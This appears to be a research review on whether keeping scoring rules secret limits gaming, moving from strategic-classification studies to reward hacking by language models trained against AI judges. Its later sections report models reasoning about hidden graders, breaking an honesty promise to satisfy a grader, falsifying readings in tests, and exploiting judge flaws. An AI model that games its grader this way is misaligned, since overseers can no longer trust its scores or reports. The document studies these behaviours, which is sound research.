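With the threshold at 0, no qualified person needs to move, so none of them can lose their place because of a wrong belief about the rule. With the threshold at 2, the published rule makes no mistakes, so hiding it can't make it more accurate. For thresholds in between, hiding the rule can help or harm.

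| Actual threshold | Error if people know it | Error if they guess 0.1 too low | Error if they guess 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 0% | 47.1% |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 19.1% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| 1.5 | 19.1% | 43.3% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 47.7% | 4.0% |

A low guess has a large effect because it stops everyone who needs to move to pass. At a threshold of 1, half of those people are qualified, so the error stays at 34.1%, but the decision-maker now refuses qualified people instead of accepting unqualified ones. A high guess deters only the people who start farthest away, who are unqualified at every threshold in the table except 2.

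Anything that helps people find the real threshold undoes the benefit of secrecy as well as the harm. A safety margin of 0.2 nearly eliminated the error when the hidden threshold was 2, but it raises the error from zero to more than 43% when the hidden threshold is 0. Most of the unqualified people who would have stopped at −0.1 now reach 0.1 and pass. If people can try again after a refusal, the error rises to 48.2%, slightly higher than if the decision-maker had published the threshold.

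A decision-maker that can publish the robust threshold of 2 therefore has no reason to hide the naive threshold of 0. Publishing 2 guarantees zero error, while hiding 0 gives zero error only if people guess low, don't allow for their own mistakes and can't retry. Secrecy is more useful to a decision-maker that has no good rule to publish, which is the case Ederer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues start from.

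### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) compared hidden and published rules in an experiment with real people. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The experiment imitated Kenyan lenders that base credit scores on this kind of data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants to use their phones like someone with a particular characteristic. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified the participant as a high earner.

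The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, and in others the app paid them for a single behaviour chosen at random, such as receiving calls. They estimated that paying one cent per text would lead to 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead to only about two extra calls.

They then built two kinds of rule, each adding up at most three behaviours so that people could understand it on a small screen. The standard rule best predicted the characteristic when nobody was trying to game it. For income, it added 0.63 cents per outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text and added 0.07 cents per incoming text. The robust rule accounted for the expected gaming. It kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, dropped incoming texts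 and subtracted 0.12 cents per evening text, because people find the number of evening texts harder to change.

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned both the rule and whether participants could see it. Participants in the hidden condition saw only the target characteristic and the possible reward. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the payment formula in plain language and could use sliders to see how different behaviour would change their pay. Nobody who had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic later received a hidden one for it.

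The table shows the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics, measured as the root mean squared error, in dollars, across all the characteristics tested. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Hidden | Disclosed | Observations when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 (0.08) | 4.64 (0.17) | 1,246 |
| Robust rule | 3.71 (0.07) | 4.13 (0.13) | 1,298 |

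Each observation is one participant in one week. The researchers used all 1,344 observations in the hidden condition to assess both rules, since participants couldn't tell which rule applied.

Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported an increase of about 8% for the robust rule. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 11% to 35% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the robust one, so disclosing the robust rule could have increased its error very little.

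The 9.3% rise in error is for a decision-maker that switches from a hidden standard rule to a published robust one. Publishing the robust rule instead of keeping it hidden raised the error by about 11%.

With disclosure, the robust rule was 11% more accurate than the standard one, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.021). The results for income alone were much less certain, with only 90 observations of the disclosed standard rule and 74 of the robust one, and no statistically significant difference.

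### Why secrecy still helped the robust rule

Ghalme and colleagues' argument might suggest that hiding the robust rule would make it less accurate. It didn't in Kenya, for several likely reasons.

Pay rose smoothly with the score, so nobody could lose all of it by stopping just short of a threshold. The robust rule also didn't need well-qualified people to make an effort. A high earner who ignored the offer still looked like a high earner, whereas a qualified person who starts at 1 and ignores a threshold of 2 looks unqualified.

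Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so the rule was far from accurate even without gaming. The robust method limits the damage from gaming but can't eliminate it, mainly because some people are better at gaming than others. If everyone added ten calls a week, the decision-maker could subtract ten calls from everyone's total. But Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability can change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th, so extra calls partly reflect skill at gaming.

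They also ran a simulation with settings chosen to show how much this can matter. Gaming was ten times easier for a random half of the people, and the decision-maker didn't know which half. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 before people responded to it and about 4,200 afterwards. The robust rule's error was 7.3 before and 6.9 afterwards.

Finally, people in the hidden condition had little idea what to do. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the rules were disclosed. Unlike Ghalme and colleagues' simulated borrowers, the Kenyan participants had no record of other people's results to learn from, so they were more like the honest reporters in Akyol and colleagues' model.

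The experiment therefore shows the effect of secrecy before people have had time to learn the rule. Lenders can't count on people remaining unaware of the rule for long. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

Some features of the study may also have made disclosure look more harmful than it usually is. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain that they favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed substantially, a criterion they added after registering their plan for the study. This tends to select rules that are easy to game. According to the 2020 version, they also held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with every participant.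 Lenders don't usually train their customers this way. On the other hand, participants had only a week to respond to each offer, and people with more time might find easier methods.

A decision-maker may be able to estimate how much disclosing a rule will reduce its accuracy before publishing it. The researchers' model used the measured costs of changing each behaviour to predict an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. But it greatly overestimated how much people would damage the standard rule, which was easier to game, predicting an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64.

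Disclosure can even improve accuracy if the people the decision-maker wants to find are the ones who can most easily change their behavior in response. Suppose high earners have cheap call plans and others don't. A rule that openly rewards calls would then make high earners easier to identify, because they would add more calls than anyone else. Björkegren and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation, where gaming improved even a standard rule's predictions.

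### When disclosure leads people to improve

All the effort in the Kenyan experiment was gaming, because making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a firm whose criteria include something that makes people better at the job.

The firm offers a fixed wage and wants to hire only highly talented applicants, but it can't observe talent directly, so it looks at two features. One is causal, meaning that improving it makes an applicant more productive, and talented applicants can improve it more easily than others. The other is merely correlated with talent, and anyone can change it with almost no effort.

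If the firm hides its algorithm, applicants know about the causal feature. They also know that the firm uses a second feature that favours talented people, but they don't know what it is, so they can't game it. If the firm publishes the algorithm, they can change both. Wang and colleagues assume, as critics of publishing usually fear, that unqualified applicants will then copy the second feature and make it useless. They show that the firm may still gain from publishing.

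An example with numbers made up for this report shows why. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are talented. The firm has noticed that 80% of talented applicants apply in the morning, compared with 20% of the others. Applicants can also take a training course, which costs talented people 6 units and others 12. The job is worth 10 units to any applicant. A bad hire costs the firm twice as much as a good one brings in, so it hires only people who are more than two thirds likely to be talented.

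- **If the firm hides the algorithm,** it can hire everyone who applies in the morning. Talented applicants expect an 80% chance of being hired, and the course could raise that to 100% at most. That increase is worth 2 units, and the course costs 6, so nobody takes it. The firm misjudges 20% of applicants.
- **If the firm publishes the algorithm,** everyone applies in the morning and the time of application reveals nothing. Talented applicants now need the course to stand out, and it is worth 6 units to them to get a job worth 10. The others won't pay 12. The firm hires the people who took the course and makes no mistakes.

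The hidden feature was useful to the firm, but it also gave talented applicants less reason to take the course. If it had given them only a 30% chance of being hired, the course could have raised that chance by as much as 70 percentage points, worth 7 units, and they would have had reason to take it even under secrecy. This explains one of the paper's more surprising results, that a firm may prefer to publish its classifier when its easily gamed feature is a strong predictor and to hide it when that feature is a weak one.

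The firm in the example could also avoid its mistakes under secrecy if everyone expected it to require the course. Talented applicants would then take the course, and the firm would be right to refuse anyone who hadn't. So secrecy doesn't always leave the firm worse off. In Wang and colleagues' model, a firm that publishes its algorithm still adjusts it to applicants' behaviour, so the benefit of disclosure doesn't come from committing to a rule in advance.

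The result depends on how much cheaper the course is for talented applicants. Suppose it costs untalented applicants 9 units instead of 12. They still don't take it under secrecy, because raising their chance of being hired from 20% to 100% is worth only 8. If the firm publishes the algorithm and hires everyone who takes the course, both groups take it, and the firm can no longer tell them apart. It would then misjudge half of all applicants, compared with 20% under secrecy. The firm can still profit from disclosure if the course makes its employees productive enough, even though the algorithm becomes less accurate.

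Applicants often lose when the firm gains from disclosure. In the first version of the example, talented applicants' expected benefit falls from 8 under secrecy to 4 under disclosure, because they then have to pay for the course, and the other applicants' falls from 2 to 0. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish its algorithm, applicants would prefer secrecy, although both sides gain from publication under some conditions.

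### Learning how to improve from other people

Applicants in the hiring model know which feature makes them more productive even when the algorithm is secret. Many people don't know this about themselves, and they look to others for guidance. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of people who try to infer a hidden scoring rule from the results of earlier applicants in their own group. A group can learn only about features on which its members differ. If nobody in the group has done an internship, for instance, its members can't tell from its records how much an internship would help.

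The groups therefore improve by different amounts, even though the decision-maker applies one rule to everyone. The researchers show that some groups can get worse under the rule that produces the most improvement overall.

For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a college gives 7 points for each unit of coursework and 5 for each unit of practical work. A unit of practical work adds 2 to a student's true quality and a unit of coursework adds only 1, but the college gives coursework more points because most students find it much easier to improve. In one small group, every student has had to choose between the two, giving up one unit of practical work for each extra unit of coursework. From past records, the group can learn only that this exchange gains 2 points, so each member makes it. Their scores rise by 2, but their true quality falls by 1. If the college had published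 the weights, they would have known that both kinds of work earned points and had reason to do more of each.

Unlike the harm Ghalme and colleagues describe, this one can occur even when every verdict is correct. The decision-maker might still end up with weaker students because it withheld advice they could have used. Whether a decision-maker should hide its rule therefore depends partly on whether it wants only to identify good applicants or also to help applicants improve.

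The table brings these results together with those of the earlier sections. The effects are on the decision-maker's accuracy unless the table states otherwise.

| Condition | Expected effect of hiding the rule | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is nearly perfect when people know it, and qualified people must move to pass | Harmful, especially if people guess low | Ghalme and colleagues; the threshold at 2 |
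| The rule makes no allowance for gaming | Helpful while people misjudge the rule or don't know how to respond | The threshold at 0; the standard rule of Björkegren and colleagues |
| The rule allows for gaming but is still imperfect, and people know little about it | Somewhat helpful | The robust rule of Björkegren and colleagues |
| People can retry freely until they pass | Little effect in either direction | The bank with unlimited applications |
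| People rely on old versions of a rule that keeps changing, and a perfect rule exists | Harmful in the worst case | Shao and colleagues |
| No published rule can stop unqualified people from imitating qualified ones | Helpful if uncertainty makes imitation not worth its cost | Cohen and colleagues |
| People dislike risk and would otherwise neglect one of two tasks | Helpful to the employer's profit if the preference for one task is slight | Ederer and colleagues |
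| An easily copied feature discourages effort on a causal one, and talented people have a large cost advantage on the causal feature | Harmful | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, but the cost advantage is small | Helpful to accuracy, though it can reduce productivity | Wang and colleagues |
| Groups must learn how to improve from their own members' results | Unequal improvement, and sometimes a decline in true quality | Bechavod and colleagues |

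## Whether a trained policy behaves like the agents in the theory

Most of the results so far concern agents who form a belief about a rule and act on it. Training a policy on a judge's scores works even if the policy has no such belief and doesn't represent a judge at all. The theory may still apply in part, because some recent models reason about how they will be graded.

### What the training algorithm uses

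Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to a prompt, and let J(y) be the judge's score for that response. Training tries to raise the expected score, which is the sum of π(y)J(y) over all possible responses. The policy's weights affect π but not J, so the gradient, meaning the change in the weights that raises the expected score fastest, is

∇ Σ π(y) J(y) = Σ J(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can add up every possible response. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy actually produces:

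E[J(y) ∇log π(y)]

Subtracting a constant b from every score doesn't change this average. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. The result is the policy gradient:

E[(J(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

In practice, the algorithm samples some responses, collects their scores, and makes those that scored above b more probable and those that scored below b less probable. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as b. It then divides each score's difference from b by the standard deviation of the group's scores. As *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) explains, a group in which every response gets the same score contributes nothing to the update.

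The formula uses only the judge's scores for the sampled responses. Two judges with different rubrics would train a policy in the same way if they gave the same scores to every response it produced. Hiding the judge's weights, prompt, rubric or reasons can therefore affect which responses the policy produces, but not how the algorithm treats a given set of responses.

The formula also applies one score to all the tokens in a response, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the main problem in training reasoning models. The score doesn't show which tokens led to it, so training also reinforces habits that merely accompany good answers. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the score depended only on whether the final answer was correct, yet training also moved the model towards its thinking mode.

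### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often charge the policy for moving away from its starting distribution, π_ref. With this KL penalty, training maximises

E[J(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where both averages are over the policy's own responses and β sets the size of the charge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a penalised objective of this kind as the standard view of training on a judge's scores.

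The best policy has a simple form. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(J(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(J(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives J(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

β log Z − β E[log(π(y) / π\*(y))]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, or

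π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(J(y)/β)

The policy's information about the judge can enter this formula only through π_ref. If the starting model was trained on text about judges favoring a certain kind of answer, it may produce that kind more often, and the exponential factor then multiplies a larger probability. If a developer includes the rubric in the policy's prompt but calculates the penalty from a copy prompted without it, π_ref and the best policy stay the same, though training may reach that policy sooner.

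### A flaw that rarely appears

Suppose all responses are equally good, but a judge overrates one type by 1 and scores the rest correctly. The odds of the overrated type, meaning its probability divided by that of everything else, are then multiplied by exp(1/β), which is about 148 if β is 0.2 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. The table compares an overrated type that starts at 0.1% of responses with one that starts at 10% (the figures are the writer's own arithmetic).

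| | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight that contain the flaw at the start | 0.8% | 57% |
| Share of responses under the best policy, β = 0.2 | 13% | 94% |
| Share of responses under the best policy, β = 0.1 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A rare flaw stays in the minority under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one it ends up in almost as many responses as a common flaw does. To reach half of all responses, a flaw must start in 0.67% of them if β is 0.2, but in only 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000, if β is 0.1.

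A rare flaw also takes longer to grow. In a minimal policy whose only adjustable number is the log odds of the flaw, with no KL penalty, the expected push on that number is the overrating times p(1 − p), where p is the flaw's current share. The push is 90 times weaker at 0.1% than at 10%. If the step size stays the same, the flaw takes about 75 times as long to grow from 0.1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%.

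If secrecy keeps the flaw at 0.1% of responses when disclosure would have brought it to 10%, it can therefore delay exploitation and, with a strong enough penalty, limit it. But secrecy doesn't remove the incentive, because the judge still adds 1 to the reward for a response with the flaw. Gunjal and colleagues' set-up would produce 320,000 responses in one pass, so a flaw with a share of 0.1% would appear about 320 times even if training never made it more common.

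If the flawed responses are really worse than the others, the incentive to produce them is smaller. If they are worse by 0.5, the judge scores them only 0.5 higher overall. With β at 0.2, the rare flaw then grows from 0.1% to about 1%, and the common one from 10% to 58%. If they are worse by more than 1, training makes them less common.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) directly tested the importance of the starting share in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, using small language models as judges, which sometimes accepted empty answers such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. They used this to calculate the pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewarded examples to expect in a training step.

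On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to a short round of preliminary training, as 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. No pattern in the main runs took hold within 300 steps if it started with fewer than about two rewarded examples per step of 256 responses. Nor did any pattern take hold in runs without the added examples, although the judge had the same flaws.

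These runs had no KL penalty, so they are evidence that a low starting share slows the policy down, but not that it lowers the end point. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the starting share affects only how long training takes to get there. Wang, Hao and colleagues also suggest rarity as the reason their policy never exploited two of the eight biases they planted in judges, and think it might have needed many more steps to find them.

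### Where the policy and the agents differ

The agents who mistook a threshold of 2 for 1.9 failed because they moved only once. A policy whose responses cluster around 1.9 will also produce some at 2 or above. The judge will accept those, and the algorithm will make them more probable.

A policy can still get stuck if nearly all its responses receive the same score. Suppose only 1 response in 10,000 passes. A group of eight then contains a pass 0.08% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from the other groups. It resembles the Prosper borrower who could have qualified but never tried, although the borrower wrongly decided that qualifying wasn't worth the cost, while the policy has failed to find an acceptable response. A judge that gives partial credit largely avoids this problem, because it scores a slightly better failure higher than a worse one.

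The more basic difference is that the theory's agents respond to an estimate g of the rule f, while training uses the judge's own scores, so g does not appear in the policy gradient. Over a long training run, the gap between g and f that makes up the price of opacity therefore has no direct counterpart. A similar gap can appear on new prompts, where no score has yet corrected the policy. Gunjal and colleagues' judge used a separate rubric for each prompt, so on an unfamiliar medical question the policy relies on behavior that worked for other questions, some of which may be wrong for this one.

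The KL penalty resembles the cost of changing features, and the two can be compared in the same units. If a type of response starts with a share of p, switching to it entirely incurs a penalty of β × log(1/p). For a share of 0.1%, the penalty is 1.38 if β is 0.2 and 0.69 if β is 0.1. The judge's reward is 1 higher for responses with the flaw, so an agent that had to switch entirely or not at all would switch only if β is 0.1. A policy can shift part of its probability instead, and the share of flawed responses rises to 13% if β is 0.2 and 96% if β is 0.1.

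The penalty also depends on how rare an answer was at the start, not on whether it games the judge. If a better kind of answer starts at 0.1% and the judge correctly scores it higher by 1, that answer also ends at 13% when β is 0.2. A developer who raises β to contain a flaw therefore holds back rare improvements just as much. The robust bank had a similar problem because its higher threshold burdened qualified applicants too, but they were closer to the threshold than unqualified applicants.

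The argument that uncertainty makes people spread their effort depends on the agent disliking gambles, but training maximises the expected score. Suppose a developer uses two rubrics and tosses a coin for each response to decide which one the judge applies. A response that scores 1 under one rubric and 0 under the other averages 0.5, so training favours it over a balanced response that scores 0.45 under both. Hiding the result of the coin toss doesn't change this. A developer who wants balance can instead use the lower of the two scores, like the employer who openly rewards only the weaker performance.

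The last difference is that true quality in the standard model depends on the agent's original features, whereas a policy's response has no earlier, more genuine version. The developer wants the response itself to be good, and training can make it better. Wang, Hao and colleagues write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They call it reward hacking when the expected bias rises while expected quality stays the same or falls. Since a score can rise through either better quality or greater bias, secrecy may slow useful learning as well as gaming.

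Quality and bias can also rise together. Wang, Hao and colleagues examined the six of their runs where the policy exploited a planted bias, and checked whether responses with the favoured feature were more likely than others to succeed in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. Exploitation began as early as step 68 or step 116 where the feature and success were at least weakly associated, but only after step 450 where responses with the feature were clearly less likely to succeed. Six runs are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern fits an algorithm that reinforces whole responses. It also means a policy can start exploiting a secret judge while learning to do the task well.

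### Policies that reason about their graders

The comparison so far treats the policy as a distribution that an algorithm reshapes. But a language model that reasons before it answers can guess who will score the answer and write for that reader. Such a policy does have an estimate g, and the strategic model describes its behavior within a single response fairly well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reliably getting high scores, which a model can do without representing its grader at all. A model is reward-seeking, in the paper's sense, only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so researchers can tell them apart only by finding out what the model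 believes or by changing its beliefs.

The simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this for OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026). They used another model to monitor o3's reasoning during part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. They counted reasoning as metagaming if it was about feedback or oversight from outside the task as described, such as hidden tests that might run after submission.

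Such reasoning became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples with explicit reasoning that the task was such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though o3 wasn't being trained on tasks of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one task metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

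What happened between that training and the release of o3 varied widely by task:

| Task | Metagaming late in capabilities training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding job that tests whether the model falsely claims success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz in which the model learns that high scores will block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Readings above a limit, which the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

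The sharp fall in the last row may mean that the model learned to behave well for its own sake, or that it stopped writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. The rates were far lower in ordinary use. After checking the monitor's flags by hand, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The high rates come from artificial tests that made oversight an obvious thing to think about. Training tasks may be closer to those tests than to everyday conversations, because they tend to have visible tests or other signs of scoring.

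A model can guess that its work will be graded even when nothing in the task says so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples from early in training. When asked to prepare a social media post, the model listed what a grader would probably check, such as a discount code and the absence of hashtags. Often its only evidence of grading was an unusually bare computer or a very detailed set of instructions. Anthropic didn't report how often this happened and saw no clear cases in the final model.

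### Beliefs that stay out of the written reasoning

A model can also be aware of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

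Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports an analysis of coding tasks in which researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to translate their activations into text. Claude then judged whether the text showed awareness of a grader, and whether the model was merely noting that a grader existed or considering how to satisfy it. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, mainly in tasks where Anthropic thought a model-based grader was especially easy to exploit. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases.

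The translation tool sometimes produces made-up details, so the researchers also compared the activations with those from prompts that did or didn't mention grading. The results broadly agreed with the tool's. Another method, sparse autoencoders, failed to detect grader awareness. The researchers analyzed a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, so the trends may differ in Mythos 5.

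The researchers then weakened the model's internal representations of a grader while it worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say that it had followed instructions. Its solutions stayed much the same, so the representations seem to have affected mainly how it presented its work. Its behaviour score also fell, which is evidence that representing the grader had helped the policy score higher, as the strategic model would predict. Anthropic found little awareness of a grader in transcripts from internal deployment, and no serious increase in misaligned behaviour when it weakened the representations.

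### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues tested the effect of beliefs most directly. They took a version of o3 from late in capabilities training and fine-tuned two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish.

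One copy had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. If the model had followed the leadership's wishes, the difference would have gone the other way. The gap was smaller for a version from earlier in training, with rates of 40% and 24%. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts.

The later model had already broken its promise nearly as often before reading any documents, so the documents that associated the grader with honesty accounted for most of the difference. The invented beliefs were also unusually explicit, and this version of o3 had received no safety training. The result shows that a belief about a grader can strongly affect behaviour, but not how often this happens in an ordinary training run. In separate tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30%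 to 32% of transcripts.

A belief can also be wrong, as in Ghalme and colleagues' model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that obeying them will score well. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Opus 4.8 to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and considered how to satisfy that grader, rather than asking what the user meant.

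Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce most wrong guesses about the judge's criteria, since these usually lower the score. This repeated feedback is an important difference from a loan applicant, who has only one chance. Secrecy may lead a reasoning policy to waste effort on imaginary criteria early in training or on unfamiliar prompts, but the judge's scores keep correcting it on familiar ones. Wrong guesses that remain after training go uncorrected and affect the people who use the model.

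### How a guess makes a flaw more common

Reasoning about the grader also changes the rare-flaw example, because it is another way for the flaw to appear. Suppose the policy guesses at its grader's preferences in 5% of responses, and one guess in five leads it to produce the flawed type of response that the judge overrates. In the other 95% of responses, the flaw still appears 0.1% of the time. The flaw then starts at about 1.1% of all responses and, by the same formula with β at 0.2, ends at 62% instead of 13%.

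The share of responses in which the policy guesses at its grader also rises, from 5% to 58%. The judge scores only the answer, but guessing becomes more common because it accompanies answers that score well. These figures come from the writer's own calculation with invented rates, but they suggest one reason why o3 and Claude might have reasoned more about graders as training went on.

Secrecy protects a judge from a policy like this only when the judge's flaws are hard to guess. AI judges are known to favor long answers and self-praise, and a model may try both without any information about the particular judge that will score it. Withholding the judge's identity or rubric protects better against exploitation of a quirk that few other judges share, such as a preference for certain words, but only until the policy produces those words by chance.

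## What happens when policies train against judges they cannot see

A policy that can't see its judge can still find the judge's flaws by chance and learn to exploit them. Four studies from 2026 looked for this by training language models on an AI judge's scores and comparing those scores with a reference score that training didn't use. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe most explicitly what their policy could see. The table compares their experiment with those of Wang, Hao and colleagues; Lyu and colleagues; and *Rubric Dropout*.

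| | Policy | Training judge | Source of the reference score | What the policy could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Only the user's message |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B, plus a bonus for a planted bias | The same judge without the bonus | Only the task, according to the paper's notation; the paper doesn't print the policy's prompt |
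| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | One of seven open-weight models | A program that checks the final answer | Nothing from the checking program; the paper doesn't state what the policy knew about the judge |
| *Rubric Dropout* | Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The method section mentions the rubric only as part of scoring |

The pattern they looked for appeared earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which found that when a policy trains against a learned reward model, its score on a more trusted measure rises, peaks and then falls.

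### A gap that grows without disclosure

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their policy on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, which only the judge received, and the judge scored responses criterion by criterion. The four main runs paired each of two judges with each subject, so the two runs within a subject differed only in the judge.

The reference panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the models applied the rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

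| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The high starting rates under GPT-4o-mini partly reflect the ordinary mistakes of a weak judge, so the increases are more informative. Even an increase could mean only that real improvements were running out and that mistakes therefore made up a larger share of what the judge newly credited. But the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. Its score there rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training score kept rising. The paper reports this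 loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% by the paper's own figures. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Both judges were equally hidden, so the difference between these runs comes from the judges' accuracy. The policy's size had little effect. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started with an exploitation rate near 39%, which rose by about 25 percentage points.

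The policy had many chances to find the judge's mistakes. It made five passes through 12,519 medical questions, with 16 responses to each, for a total of about a million scored responses. The KL penalty was also weak (its coefficient was 0.01). Under the formula used for the rare-flaw example, a flaw that adds 0.1 to the score would have its odds multiplied by about 22,000, though this is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales the scores.

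These runs show that a gap can grow when the policy sees neither the judge nor the rubric. They can't show whether secrecy made the gap smaller, because there was no matching run in which the policy had information about its judge. The other three studies vary the judge, its flaws, the starting policy or the criteria that count, but they don't compare a hidden judge with a disclosed one either.

### Hidden criteria and shared mistakes

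Hiding the rubric kept useful information from the policy. As a diagnostic, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt when it answered test questions. Before any training, this raised the panel's score from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Without the rubric in its prompt, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores never got above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

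A likely reason is that each question had its own rubric, so learning the criteria for one question gave only limited help with the next. The judge's mistakes were much more uniform. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. For example, it listed two symptoms when the criterion required three.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
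- In 29%, the response made a related point, or merely touched on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A policy that has learned to mention every likely topic in vague terms could therefore benefit from either judge's mistakes. Hiding the judge's identity probably gives little protection against flaws that most judges share.

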